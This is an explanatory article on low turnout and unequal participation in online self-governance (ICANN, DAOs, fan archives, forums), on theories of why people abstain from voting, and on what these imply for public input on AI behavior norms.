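# Low turnout and unequal participation in online self-governance, and what they imply for public input on AI behavior

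## What counts as participation, and how turnout is measured

In online self-governance, the users or members of an online service or community propose, discuss or vote on its rules. Discussion forums, fan archives, standards bodies, cities and blockchain projects have all tried some version of it, and usually few of the people who could take part do so. It is hard to say how few, because a single vote can have several correct turnout figures and people who complain about "low participation" often mean different things by it.

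### The main forms

The simplest form of participation is a direct vote on a platform's rules, such as the three Facebook held between 2009 and 2012. The organizer often sets a participation threshold, or quorum, which is the minimum number or share of people who must take part. If turnout falls below it, the proposal lapses or the vote is not binding.

Some systems require a proposal or candidate to have a certain number of supporters before reaching the ballot. In 2000 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's addressing system, let members of the public join online and elect five of its directors. A candidate nominated by members needed the support of 2% of the members in a region or 20 people, whichever was greater. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) lists 315 members in Africa, where 2% would have meant seven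 supporters, so the minimum of 20 applied.

That ICANN vote was an election of officers, in which members choose the directors or moderators who make or enforce the rules. A comment period is less demanding. The organizer publishes a draft, anyone may respond, and the organizer decides what to do with the responses.

Blockchain projects have added votes weighted by money. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), the people who hold its blockchain token control its rules and funds. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) describes DAOs as organizations under a smart contract, a program that enforces the rules automatically, and counts over 13,000 of them in 2022, with 1.6 million participants. Where each token carries one vote, a member with 1,000 tokens outvotes 900 members with one token each.

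Surveys are a borderline case of participation because the organizer picks the questions, usually picks the respondents, and makes the final decision. They matter here because companies often run a survey when they might have held a vote.

### One vote, several turnouts

Turnout is the number of people who vote divided by the number entitled to vote. Voters are usually easy to count, but the number entitled to vote is hard to determine, especially online, where nobody keeps a reliable register of who belongs.

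A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 400,000 are active in a given month. When it announces a vote on its rules, 50,000 people see the notice and 2,000 vote.

| Denominator | Number | Turnout | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | What share of the formal membership stands behind the result? |
| Monthly active users | 400,000 | 0.5% | What share of the people who will live under the rule had a hand in it? |
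| People who saw the notice | 50,000 | 4% | Of those who knew about the vote, how many thought it worth their time? |

If every account may vote, turnout is strictly 0.2%, and the 4% is a response rate among people who saw the notice. The 0.2% is not always the more useful figure, since the million accounts include abandoned accounts, second accounts and bots. The 4% helps show what went wrong. The notice reached one in eight active users (supposing that everyone who saw it was active), and one in 25 of those voted. If the platform had shown the notice to all 400,000 active users and kept the same response rate, it would have collected 16,000 votes, which is still only 4% of active users. Better publicity would have helped a good deal, but the larger problem was that few of the people who saw the notice voted.

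Political scientists have faced this problem for decades. Wisconsin Watch (2022) collected three figures for American turnout in 2020: 67% of eligible voters, 94% of registered voters and 63% of people of voting age. MIT Election Lab reports that analysts usually prefer the eligible population, though the choice depends on the purpose and the available data. International IDEA's *Voter Turnout Database Codebook* (2018), which documents a worldwide collection of election results, bases turnout on registered voters and also gives it for the voting-age population. It warns that electoral rolls can include duplicates and dead people, and that the voting-age figure is an estimate that includes people who aren't eligible to vote. A platform's list of accounts has the same faults as a bad electoral roll, probably to a greater degree.

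The ICANN election shows how much a turnout figure can depend on the group it is measured against. ICANN's (2000) preliminary registration figures add up to about 158,600 people. Registrants then had to activate their membership with a code sent by post, and 76,183 did. Votes were cast by 34,035 people, which is 45% of activated members but only 21% of registrants. ICANN used the 45% figure and quoted an official of the company that ran the ballot, who said that such elections usually draw 13–18%. HPCwire (2000) listed low voter turnout among the election's problems. ICANN's figure is correct but flattering, because anyone who registers online, waits for a letter and then goes back to enter a code has already shown more interest than most.

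Small communities sometimes publish figures for each step between the membership list and the vote. The Music Encoding Initiative, a group that maintains a standard for digital sheet music, had 435 people on its list for one board election, including some duplicates and about 30 dead addresses. Its mail system delivered 391 emails; 211 people opened one, 124 visited the ballot and 120 voted. Turnout was 27.6% of the list, but 97% of those who visited the ballot voted. In a 2011 moderator election at Server Fault, a question-and-answer site for system administrators, 3,834 people could vote, 566 visited the election page and 310 voted, according to figures that a user posted on Meta Server Fault. Turnout was 8% of those eligible, or 55% of visitors. In both elections, most of the people who didn't vote never visited the voting page, but at Server Fault nearly half of the visitors also left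 without voting.

In token votes, turnout also depends on whether it is measured by tokens or by holders. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 token holders, ten of whom own 60% of the tokens, and only those ten vote. Turnout is 60% of tokens but 1% of holders.

### Few voters, unusual voters and a busy minority

Complaints about participation conflate three separate problems. The first is low turnout. The second is participant skew, where those who take part differ in age, education, sex, opinion or activity from those entitled to. The third is concentration, also called participation inequality, where a small share of members supplies most of the contributions or votes.

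Each can occur alone. Imagine a forum of 1,000 members, 500 of whom want stricter moderation and 500 of whom do not.

- Twenty members vote, ten from each camp, one ballot each. Turnout is a dismal 2%, but the voters' opinions match the membership's and nobody has more say than anyone else.
- All 500 supporters of strict moderation vote, and 300 opponents do. Turnout is 80% and each voter has one ballot, but the forum records a 62.5% majority for a position that half its members hold.
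- Everyone votes, and the result is an even split. However, ten members, five from each camp, wrote 95 of the 100 proposals on the ballot. Turnout is perfect and the voters are the whole membership, while the agenda is the work of 1% of them.

Skewed turnout is a bigger problem than low turnout if the aim is to learn what members want. If a share *p* of members favors a rule, and turnout is *a* among supporters and *b* among opponents, the share of votes in favor is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When members split evenly, this reduces to *a* / (*a* + *b*). If supporters are then twice as likely to vote as opponents, the rule gets 67% of the vote whether the turnouts are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%, so a campaign that doubles everyone's turnout doesn't change the error.

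Conversely, a random sample of 2,000 people is enough to measure a yes-or-no opinion to within about two percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether the platform has 100,000 users or 100 million. This is part of the case for sortition, which means filling a decision-making or advisory body by lottery. The 2,000 voters on the invented platform chose to take part, so this margin of error doesn't apply to them.

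Low turnout is still a warning sign because it leaves room for skew. In the forum above, the most lopsided result possible at 80% turnout is 62.5%, but at 2% turnout all twenty voters could come from one camp. In practice, low turnout and skew often occur together. MIT Election Lab notes that turnout in American local elections is much lower than in federal ones, and that local voters differ much more from non-voters. Low turnout also does harm even when the voters are typical of the membership. A company can more easily ignore 2,000 people than 200,000, and members who lose a vote may not accept a result decided by 0.2% of the membership.

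### Three meanings of "turnout collapse"

Turnout collapse is a fall in turnout to a level too low for the vote to serve its purpose. Writers use the phrase for at least three situations.

Turnout may fall over successive votes. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the non-profit behind the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, elects its board by a vote of members. OTW (2024) reported that 3,415 of 14,959 eligible members had voted, or 22.8%, down from 27.8% and 4,247 voters in 2023. A year later, OTW (2025) reported 2,197 voters out of 15,138, or 14.5%. The electorate stayed at about 15,000 throughout, so turnout fell because the number of voters dropped by nearly half. Three elections are too few to tell a lasting decline from a few uninteresting contests, and the 2025 vote could still fill a board.

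Turnout may also fall because membership grows. If a forum goes from 1,000 members and 200 voters to 100,000 members and 2,000 voters, turnout drops from 20% to 2% even though ten times as many people vote. FairVote's *Voter Turnout* makes the same point about automatic voter registration, which can increase the number of ballots cast but lower turnout among registered voters because it adds so many people to the roll. Most platforms work like automatic registration, since opening an account to read or shop also makes someone eligible to vote. A falling percentage in a growing community is therefore weak evidence that members have lost interest, and it needs to be reported alongside the number of voters.

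Finally, a vote may miss its participation threshold. This can happen even if turnout hasn't fallen, because the organizer may have set a threshold that no vote was ever likely to reach. Whether a vote meets the threshold also depends on the denominator. Suppose the invented platform requires 1% participation. Its 2,000 voters fall short if that means 1% of all accounts (10,000 votes) or of monthly active users (4,000), but easily meet the requirement if it means 1% of people who saw the notice (500). A threshold set as a percentage of accounts also rises with every new sign-up, including sign-ups by people who never come back, whereas a fixed number gets easier to reach as the community grows.

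### AI behavior norms

AI behavior norms are the written principles and defaults for how an AI model should respond, such as what it should refuse, whose instructions take priority, and how it should handle contested questions. The two main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) found that only these two companies publish stand-alone documents of this kind and also use them in training. They also found that employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation but no democratic process.

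According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on staff can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and external reviewers. The public can comment on OpenAI's Spec, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited opinions on the values and trade-offs in the October version. OpenAI has also gathered views from over 1,000 people worldwide and reviewed them internally before changing the Spec.

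Turnout can't be calculated for public input on AI behavior, because nobody has said who would be entitled to vote. The electorate could be paying customers, everyone who uses the model, or everyone it affects, including people who have never used a chatbot. Anyone who proposes a public vote has to choose an electorate, and that choice could change measured turnout far more than any effort to get people to vote.

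### What each kind of evidence can show

Activity logs record what every account did, so they are the best measure of how concentrated participation is. Researchers can use them to test the 90-9-1 rule of thumb, which holds that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% contribute most of the content. The logs don't show the opinions of users who only read. Votes on large platforms show how people behave when a rule is at stake, but there have been very few of them. Government participation platforms are more useful for measuring how participants differ from the wider population, because researchers can compare participants with census data or voter files. DAOs and volunteer communities vote repeatedly and publish the counts, so they are the best source on how turnout declines over time, though in DAOs one person can hold several blockchain wallets.

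All of these records show what happened but don't establish why. Researchers can test whether a particular change raises participation by running experiments that change the invitation or reward for some people and not others. These experiments usually cover one community over a short period.

Surveys can reach people who never vote or post, whom logs and ballots miss. But some people decline to answer, and those who do answer tend to overstate their participation. MIT Election Lab cites a survey in which 78% of respondents said they had voted in the 2012 American election, when actual turnout was 58%. If people overstate their past voting that much, they probably also overstate how likely they are to vote on a chatbot's rules.

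## Why a rational user abstains: theories of voting and of staying uninformed

Most people who skip a vote on a platform's rules have a decent reason. Their vote almost certainly won't change the result, and deciding how to vote takes time. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in national elections, and have found it harder to explain why anyone votes than why people abstain.

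### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs (1957) assumed in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that people gather information only when they expect it to be worth more than the time and money it takes. Even a free document takes time to read. Information can help voters choose the side that would serve them better, but they gain from that choice only if their own vote decides the election, which almost never happens in a large electorate. Downs concluded that for most citizens the expected gain doesn't justify even a trivial effort to learn, however much they stand to lose if the wrong side wins.

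Rational ignorance is choosing to stay uninformed because learning takes more effort than the expected benefit is worth. Downs denied that it was unpatriotic apathy. A person can care a great deal about the result of a vote and still be right not to study the issues.

Such people still know something, because everyone picks up what Downs called "free" information from small talk, a newspaper at the barber's or the car radio. A chatbot user today might see a headline about a strange answer or a screenshot a friend posted. On Downs's account, most people have no reason to go further and read the rules themselves.

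Downs listed four kinds of people who do become informed: those who enjoy it, those who expect a very close result, those who want to change other people's votes, and those who want to lobby the government directly. On a platform, these would be hobbyists, campaigners and businesses whose income depends on the rule, so informed users are unlikely to resemble the rest. Downs thought that because becoming informed takes time and money, people with more resources have more than their share of influence, even where everybody has exactly one vote.

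### Why common interests don't solve the problem

All users might be better off if everyone read the proposals and voted carefully. But each user benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not they helped create it, and can't create one alone. Downs wrote, in a passage from his book that Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, that each voter is therefore motivated to "shirk his share of the costs", and that the election then fails to reflect the true consent of the governed.

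In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson extended the argument to groups such as unions, cartels and farm lobbies. He argued that members of a large group won't contribute to a common goal unless someone forces them to or offers a separate reward to those who do, even if they unanimously agree on the goal and how to reach it. He was rejecting the earlier assumption that a group with a common interest would act on it because its members act on their own interests.

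In a small group, by contrast, such as five volunteers running a forum, one member may gain enough from a good rule to write it herself. Olson still expected small groups to do less than would be best for them. He also noticed a tendency for members with less at stake to exploit those with more. For example, the forum's most committed volunteer ends up reading every proposal while the other four benefit.

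If Olson is right, a platform's ten million ordinary users will be badly organized compared with the twenty companies that build products on it, even if the users have more to lose in total. But he was writing about organizations with an economic purpose, and he said his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic ones. A volunteer-run fan archive probably resembles those more than a cartel, so the theory should fit it less well than it fits a commercial platform.

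### The calculus of voting

The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned the decision to vote into a short formula. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, began with an embarrassment for earlier work: theorists had tried to explain politics as rational choice and had ended up concluding that voting is irrational. In their version, a person votes if

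*pB* + *D* > *C*

- *p* is the pivotal probability, the chance that this one vote changes the result.
- *B* is the benefit to the voter if the preferred side wins instead of the other.
- *D* is whatever the voter gets from the act of voting itself, such as the satisfaction of having done a civic duty. It doesn't depend on who wins.
- *C* is the cost of voting, mainly time and trouble.

To calculate *p*, suppose that *n* other people vote yes or no, where *n* is an even number, and that each is equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest. One more vote decides the matter only if the others tie. There are 2ⁿ equally likely ways for them to vote, and the number that give a tie is the number of ways of choosing *n*/2 yes voters out of *n*. Dividing the number of ties by the total, and using a standard approximation for large factorials, gives

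*p* ≈ √(2/(π*n*)) ≈ 0.8/√*n*

With 100 other voters, the chance of a tie is about 8%. It falls in proportion to 1/√*n* because the number of yes votes usually lands within about √*n* of half, and a tie is only one of the results in that range.

In Facebook's last user vote, in 2012, 668,872 people took part. The square root of that number is about 818, so in an evenly split vote of that size the pivotal probability would be about 1 in 1,000. This is surprisingly high. (It compares a correct vote with an incorrect one. If a coin toss settles ties, a correct vote is worth half as much compared with abstaining.)

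Suppose a user would pay $20 to have her preferred rule and values her time at $15 an hour. A correct vote is then worth $20 divided by about 1,000, or 2 cents. Reading the proposals for twenty minutes costs her $5. Even if reading were certain to turn an incorrect vote into a correct one, it would be worth her time only if she valued the rule at more than $5,000.

A tie is most likely when each of the other voters has an even chance of voting yes. If each votes yes with probability *q*, the chance of a tie is the figure above multiplied by (4*q*(1 − *q*)) to the power *n*/2, which shrinks extremely fast as *q* moves away from one half.

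| What the user believes about the other 668,872 voters | Chance that they tie | Value of a correct vote when *B* is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 50% likely to vote yes | 1 in 1,000 | 2 cents |
| Each is 50.1% likely to vote yes | 1 in 3,900 | 0.5 cents |
| Each is 50.5% likely to vote yes | 1 in 340 quadrillion | Practically nothing |
| Each is 51% likely to vote yes | 1 in 10⁶¹ | Practically nothing |
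| The probability is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and she has no idea where | 1 in 134,000 | 0.015 cents |

The absurd numbers for 50.5% and 51% come from assuming that she knows the odds exactly, which nobody does before a vote. The last row is closer to a real voter's situation. In that row, the chance of a tie is about 5/*n*, so ten times as many voters makes a tie a tenth as likely.

Advisory votes reduce *p* further. If there is only a one in ten chance that the company will let the majority decide, the best case falls from 2 cents to 0.2 cents. A company might instead treat the tally as a gauge of opinion, so that a 70% majority changes its policy more than a 55% majority would. According to *Voting as Communicating*, which studies elections where votes influence the winner's policy, the usual pivotal calculation no longer applies when every vote has some marginal influence. Voting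 may then be worthwhile even when the result is lopsided. But if policy moves in proportion to the vote, one person among 668,872 moves it by 1/668,872 of the distance, which is worth 0.003 cents on the same $20.

### Voting is cheap and learning is expensive

Popular accounts often confuse the effort of voting with the effort of becoming informed. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, a textbook chapter, uses "rational ignorance" for a theory of why people don't vote, but the argument in Downs's article was about becoming informed. Downs thought voting took very little effort, and reasoned that because so many people can therefore vote, no single vote is likely to matter.

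The difference is larger online. Clicking a button might take a minute, which costs the user in the example above 25 cents, while the reading costs her $5. The benefit of reading is also smaller than the benefit of a correct vote, because she might have voted correctly anyway. If she has a 70% chance of picking the right side on instinct and a 95% chance after reading, the reading is worth a quarter of *pB*, or half a cent in the best case in the table.

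A platform can make it easier to vote much more readily than it can make it easier to learn about the proposals. It can put a ballot on the home page and fill in the user's details. This should raise turnout, but it gives the additional voters no new reason to read the proposals.

Low turnout partly corrects itself, since each abstention raises *p* for the people who remain. In the evenly split case, a correct vote is worth 25 cents when about 4,000 people take part. If everyone were like this user, participation would settle at around 4,000 at most if they already knew the right answer, and at about nine if they first had to spend twenty minutes reading.

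Neither number depends on the size of the membership. Four thousand voters is 4% of a platform with 100,000 members and 0.004% of one with 100 million. So the simple model predicts that the turnout rate will collapse as a community grows, even if no member loses interest. It also suggests why organizers might prefer to choose a few people by lot, since each would have a much better chance of affecting the decision.

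### Abstaining to leave the choice to others

In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) showed that low turnout can result from people who know little sensibly leaving a decision to people who know more. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth.

In their simplest example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap to implement and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost. The others believe there is a 90% chance that it is high. Voting takes no time or effort.

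An uninformed voter who is 90% sure that the status quo is better would tend to vote for it. But if all the uninformed voters do that, one of their votes can matter only when some informed voters have chosen the alternative, which they do only when it is cheap. Her vote would then change the result only when the alternative is better. If the uninformed voters all switch to the alternative, they risk passing it when it is expensive. If the others abstain, she can change the result only by voting against a single informed voter, who is right. She therefore does better to abstain too, despite her confidence in the status quo.

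The full model adds partisans, who support one side whatever the facts. Just enough uninformed independents vote to offset the larger partisan camp's lead, and the rest abstain, which leaves the decision to the informed independents. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, 36% of the electorate are partisans of one side, 28% are partisans of the other and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. About 24% of the electorate abstains, and the informed independents, who are less than 4%, determine the winner. As the electorate grows, the chance that it makes the same choice as a fully informed electorate approaches 100%.

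This is a much more cheerful conclusion than Downs's, but it needs several conditions:

- The independents want the same thing and would agree if they all knew the facts.
- Some of them do know the facts, and vote accordingly.
- The uninformed independents know roughly how many partisans each side has, and outnumber the gap between the two camps. If there are too few of them, they all vote for the weaker side and nobody abstains.
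- Voting is free.

The last condition causes the most trouble. Feddersen and Pesendorfer acknowledged that if voting took time or effort, participation in their model would disappear in large elections unless people benefited from voting itself. If only informed people and partisans get that benefit, the result can be worse than holding no vote.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 30 will support a proposed rule regardless and 10 will oppose it regardless. The other 960 are independents, ten of whom have looked into the rule and found that it would backfire. If voting takes no effort, 20 uninformed independents vote no to cancel the committed supporters' 20-vote lead, the ten informed ones also vote no, and the rule fails by 40 votes to 30. If voting takes some effort and the uninformed abstain, the rule passes by 30 votes to 20. Turnout is 7% when the harmful rule fails and 5% when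 it passes, so turnout would hardly help an observer tell the two cases apart.

There is some evidence that people do abstain for this reason. In the 1994 Illinois election, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed state constitutional amendment, so nearly a million people who had already made the effort to vote left that question blank. Fatigue is a poor explanation, because constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot. Something similar may have happened in the Server Fault election, where nearly half of those who opened the election page left without voting, although some of them may have found the candidates' statements too long.

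Laboratory evidence is more direct. *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory* found that participants behaved as if they were aware of the curse. They didn't compensate for it completely, but turnout and margins of victory came close to the theoretical predictions. People can evidently delegate by abstaining when an experimenter has set up a problem with a right answer. This doesn't show that most non-voters on a platform are delegating, and people who never saw the notice aren't.

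### Why does anybody vote?

The obvious objection to the calculus of voting is that it underpredicts turnout. A theory built only on *p*, *B* and *C* predicts that almost nobody will vote in a national election, because a single ballot is so unlikely to decide the result. *The Ethical Voter* cites a B. F. Skinner character who observes that a man is more likely to die on the way to the polls than to cast the decisive ballot. Yet about two thirds of eligible Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election.

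Riker and Ordeshook explained turnout with *D*, the satisfaction people get from fulfilling a duty to vote, which outweighs the little time and effort voting takes. This is plausible as psychology, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any decision to vote or stay at home can be explained afterwards by assuming that *D* was large or small.

Downs anticipated this danger in the introduction to *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, where he warned against the circular argument that all behavior is rational because the person must have thought it worthwhile. He imagined a man who prefers one party but votes for the other because his wife has a tantrum if he doesn't. Keeping the peace may be sensible, but Downs counted the vote as politically irrational because its purpose wasn't to select a government. By that standard, much of what goes into *D* falls outside his theory.

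A defender can reply that duty is a real motive and that the formula still makes testable predictions about changes. If *D* stays the same, more people should vote when the contest is close, the stakes are high or the ballot is easy to reach. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer noted that American voters often skip the minor contests further down the ballot. This is awkward for the defense, because a single vote is more likely to be decisive in those contests and the voters have already made the trip to the polls.

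Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people vote to express themselves, much as fans cheer at a match without supposing that one more voice will win the game. Because a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive, voters give up almost nothing by using it to express sympathy, loyalty or anger, and they may vote for something they wouldn't choose if the decision were theirs alone. A user might vote for a chatbot that refuses to discuss medication, because caution feels responsible, and then be annoyed when it won't answer a question about her own prescription. This account is as hard to refute as the one based on duty unless researchers measure the wish to express something separately from the vote itself.

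In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) reconsidered *B* without relying on *D*. They showed that for voters with "social" preferences, who care about other people's welfare, the expected value of voting stays roughly the same whatever the size of the electorate. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result also affects more people.

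Suppose the user believes that the $20 rule would be worth that much to each of 100 million users, and that she values a dollar for a stranger at a thousandth of a dollar for herself. The benefit to others is then worth $2 million to her. With a 1 in 134,000 chance of a tie, a correct vote is worth about $15, compared with 0.015 cents if she considers only herself. That easily justifies the minute it takes to vote. Reading improves her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, which is worth about $3.70 and nearly covers its $5 cost. A correct vote is still worth about $15 if the platform and the number of voters both grow tenfold.

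This reply is better than duty because it helps predict when people will vote. If the rule is worth only 20 cents to each user, the same calculation gives 15 cents, and she shouldn't bother. It also depends on her believing that her side is better for other people. If half the users would gain $20 from the rule and half would lose $20, the net benefit to others is zero, and an altruist who knows this has no more reason to vote than an egoist.

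### Predictions for platform and AI rules

Schools, parties and governments spend years telling people they should vote in national elections. Nobody does this for votes on terms of service, so *D* is probably small for most platform votes. The calculus of voting then predicts a few thousand voters at most, however many accounts there are, and fewer if the company keeps the final say. For an AI company with hundreds of millions of users, turnout would be close to 0%.

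Those few voters would also be unusual. A business that sells a medical chatbot built on someone else's model has a lot to gain from a looser rule on drug doses, and can pay an employee to follow the debate. Downs and Olson would both expect it to take part more than the patients do. Volunteer communities have a better chance of getting ordinary members to take part, since people who work together on an archive may feel some duty to it. Most chatbot users don't know each other, so such a duty is harder to establish among them.

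If people vote to express themselves, turnout should depend more on how strongly they feel about the question than on whether the vote is close or binding. A ballot on whether a chatbot may write erotica would attract far more interest than one on whose instructions take priority when a business and its customer disagree, although the second might affect more conversations. An organizer who saw a large turnout on the first question would be wrong to expect the same on the second.

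The altruistic account gives the most reason to expect users to vote on AI behavior norms, because a rule for a popular model affects a very large number of people, including some who never use it. On this account, a large user base does not discourage voting. But users would have to believe that the vote will change the model's behavior, that the change matters to others, and that they know which answer is better. Many disputes about AI behavior are about values, where it is hard to be confident about which answer is better.

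These accounts differ on what should happen as a community grows. If members vote only for their own benefit, the number of voters should level off and turnout should fall, whereas turnout should stay roughly steady if they vote for everyone's benefit. Comparing communities of different sizes is an imperfect test, though, because large ones are usually also more anonymous, and any sense of duty to vote is likely to be weaker in them.

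Strategic abstention is most plausible when voters share an aim and the question is factual, such as whether a particular refusal prevents harm. A user may reasonably leave that question to people who have studied it. But the organizer cannot tell from the tally whether a user abstained out of trust or because they had given up on the company.

Surveys avoid part of the problem. The organizer contacts people directly, which makes answering easy, and may pay them, so the answers needn't come only from enthusiasts. But a respondent whose answer is one of 2,000, in a survey the company can ignore, still has little reason to spend twenty minutes reading the rules first. And people who would have left the question blank on a ballot, because they thought others knew better, may answer anyway when an interviewer asks.

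## What activity logs show about the 90-9-1 pattern

If most people have little reason to vote on a platform's rules, they may also have little reason to post or edit. Online communities keep much better records of posts and edits than of votes. The best-known summary of those records is the 90-9-1 rule of thumb, in which 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% contribute heavily. Researchers have since found very unequal participation in forums, wikis, news comments and fact-checking, but the size of the heavily contributing group and its share of the work vary a great deal, as do the definitions of a "user".

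### Where the numbers came from

Will Hill studied unequal participation at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s, when Jakob Nielsen also worked there. In *Community is Dead; Long Live Mega-Collaboration*, Nielsen (1997) credited the term "participation inequality" to Hill. Nielsen claimed that a few users contribute the overwhelming majority of content while most post rarely or never, but he gave no figures.

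Emergic's *Creators, Synthesizers and Consumers* (2006) relayed an example from Bradley Horowitz of Yahoo, who suggested that in the company's discussion groups, 1% of users might start a group or a thread, 10% might write something and 100% benefit. *1% create, 10% comment, 89% just use* repeats his example and adds that earlier counts had attributed about 80% of content to 20% of users. In October 2006, Nielsen proposed the 90-9-1 pattern in *Participation Inequality* (2006).

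None of the data in Nielsen's article shows a 90-9-1 split:

- On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the most active 3% of posters wrote 25% of the messages. People who posted only once wrote 27%.
- About 5% of internet users had a blog, and 0.1% posted daily.
- Wikipedia had 68,000 active contributors, which Nielsen compared with its 32 million visitors in the United States alone to get 0.2%. The busiest 1,000 people made about two thirds of the edits.
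- Amazon's top 100 reviewers had written 167,113 book reviews. Nielsen didn't give the total number of reviews, so their share is unknown.

The Usenet figures came from Whittaker, Terveen and colleagues (1998), who studied 500 randomly selected newsgroups over six months, according to AcaWiki's *The dynamics of mass interaction*. Nielsen reported that a random message was as likely to come from one of 19,000 frequent posters as from one of 580,000 infrequent ones. The average frequent poster therefore wrote about 30 times as many messages as the average infrequent one. That split is very unequal, but far from 1% of users writing nearly everything. The figures also cover only people who posted, so they can't show whether 90% of users were silent.

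Nielsen wrote only that participation "often more or less" follows the rule, and he thought better design might get a site to 80-16-4. He was more confident that the most active 1% differ from other users, but he offered no data on this.

### Four health forums

Van Mierlo (2014) found very few earlier tests of the rule when he tested it in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*. He used 4 to 11 years of records from each of four support sites, for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. After removing the moderators' accounts, he ranked the members of each site by number of posts and split them into the top 1%, the next 9% and the rest.

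| Group | Accounts | Posts | Share of posts | Posts per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 641 | 425,415 | 73.6% | 664 |
| Next 9% | 5,759 | 143,066 | 24.7% | 25 |
| Remaining 90% | 57,590 | 9,868 | 1.7% | 0.17 |

The average member of the top group wrote about 3,900 times as many posts as the average member of the bottom group, which produced one post for every six accounts.

Van Mierlo concluded that the 1% rule held on all four sites, but his groups contain 1%, 9% and 90% of members because he defined them that way. Even if every member of a forum posted daily, this method would label the bottom 90% "lurkers", the usual word for people who read without posting. Dividing users into fixed percentiles can show how unevenly posts are spread among them, but not how many users never post.

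Van Mierlo also counted 12,409 accounts (19.4%) that had posted at least once, so about 81% of members, rather than 90%, had never posted. Roughly 6,000 of the people he classed as lurkers had posted, usually once or twice.

The totals also depend heavily on the smoking forum, which supplied 89% of all the posts. The top 1% wrote 75% of the posts on that forum, compared with between 59% and 63% on each of the other three sites.

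The share of people who post also depends on who is counted. Van Mierlo counted registered accounts, but anyone could read the forums without registering. If there were four unregistered readers for every registered one (an invented figure, since nobody could count them reliably), the share of readers who had ever posted would fall from 19% to 4%. But the registered accounts had built up over as much as a decade, and presumably include many people who looked around once and never came back. It would be misleading to count them as silent members of the community in 2012.

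Van Mierlo advised managers not to spend resources on engaging lurkers, because they "generate limited or no network value". But he also cited research on the panic site which found that lurkers completed more of its treatment sessions than the people who posted. Many lurkers had evidently come for the treatment. Silence on a forum is therefore weak evidence that a member doesn't care about the service, and a poor reason to leave them out of decisions about it.

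### Measuring concentration

Researchers usually describe concentration with tools from the study of income, such as the Lorenz curve. To draw one, they rank people from least to most active and plot the share of all contributions made by the bottom 10%, the bottom 20% and so on. If everyone contributes equally, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the contributions, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

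The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and almost 1 when one person in a large group does everything.

The Gini coefficient for the same set of posts depends a lot on whether it includes people who wrote nothing. Van Mierlo's figures imply a coefficient of at least 0.96 for all registered accounts, but a minimum of only about 0.80 for people who had posted at least once. These are minimums because they assume that everyone within a group posted equally often.

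Comparisons between communities are easy to misread because some studies count silent accounts and others don't. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) analyzed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. The top 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, and the bottom half wrote 15%. On van Mierlo's health forums the top 10% wrote 98% of the posts, but that figure counts silent accounts, while Kim and Noh counted only people who had commented. Without the silent accounts, van Mierlo's 641 heaviest posters are the top 5%, and they wrote 74% of the posts. The health forums were still more concentrated than Naver, but by much less than the 98% and 50% figures suggest. Nielsen was right that participation is unequal, but no single set of percentages describes both places.

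For self-governance, it matters whether occasional contributors turn up when the stakes are high. Kim and Noh's results are not encouraging. Comments on political news were more concentrated among a few users than comments on any other kind of news, and comments on popular stories were more concentrated than those on obscure ones. Using a language model they trained to classify comments, Kim and Noh also found that frequent commenters were more likely to post insults or hateful remarks.

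They also found that inequality jumped during presidential elections, but this is harder to interpret, because a rising Gini coefficient can mean either that regulars are writing a larger share of the comments or that many newcomers have each written one. For example, if ten regulars write ten comments each and an election brings in 90 newcomers who write one each, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.43, even though the regulars' share of the comments falls from 100% to 53%.

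### How extreme is the top?

Nielsen thought that activity follows a Zipf curve, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. This is a form of power law, in which the number of people who make *x* contributions is proportional to 1/*x*^α for some fixed α. If α is 2, people with 1,000 edits are a hundredth as common as people with 100, and people with 10,000 are a hundredth as common as people with 1,000.

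Power laws have a heavy tail, so very large values are rare but much more common than in an exponential distribution. In a community where output has a heavy tail, a few members will probably produce hundreds of times the average.

Tenorio-Fornés, Arroyo and Hassan (2022), in *Participation in wiki communities*, tested this on all 6,676 wikis with at least 100 registered contributors on Fandom, a wiki-hosting company. They couldn't rule out a simple power law for 83% of the wikis. But for 99.3% of them, a truncated power law fit at least as well as every alternative distribution they tested, and better than at least one.

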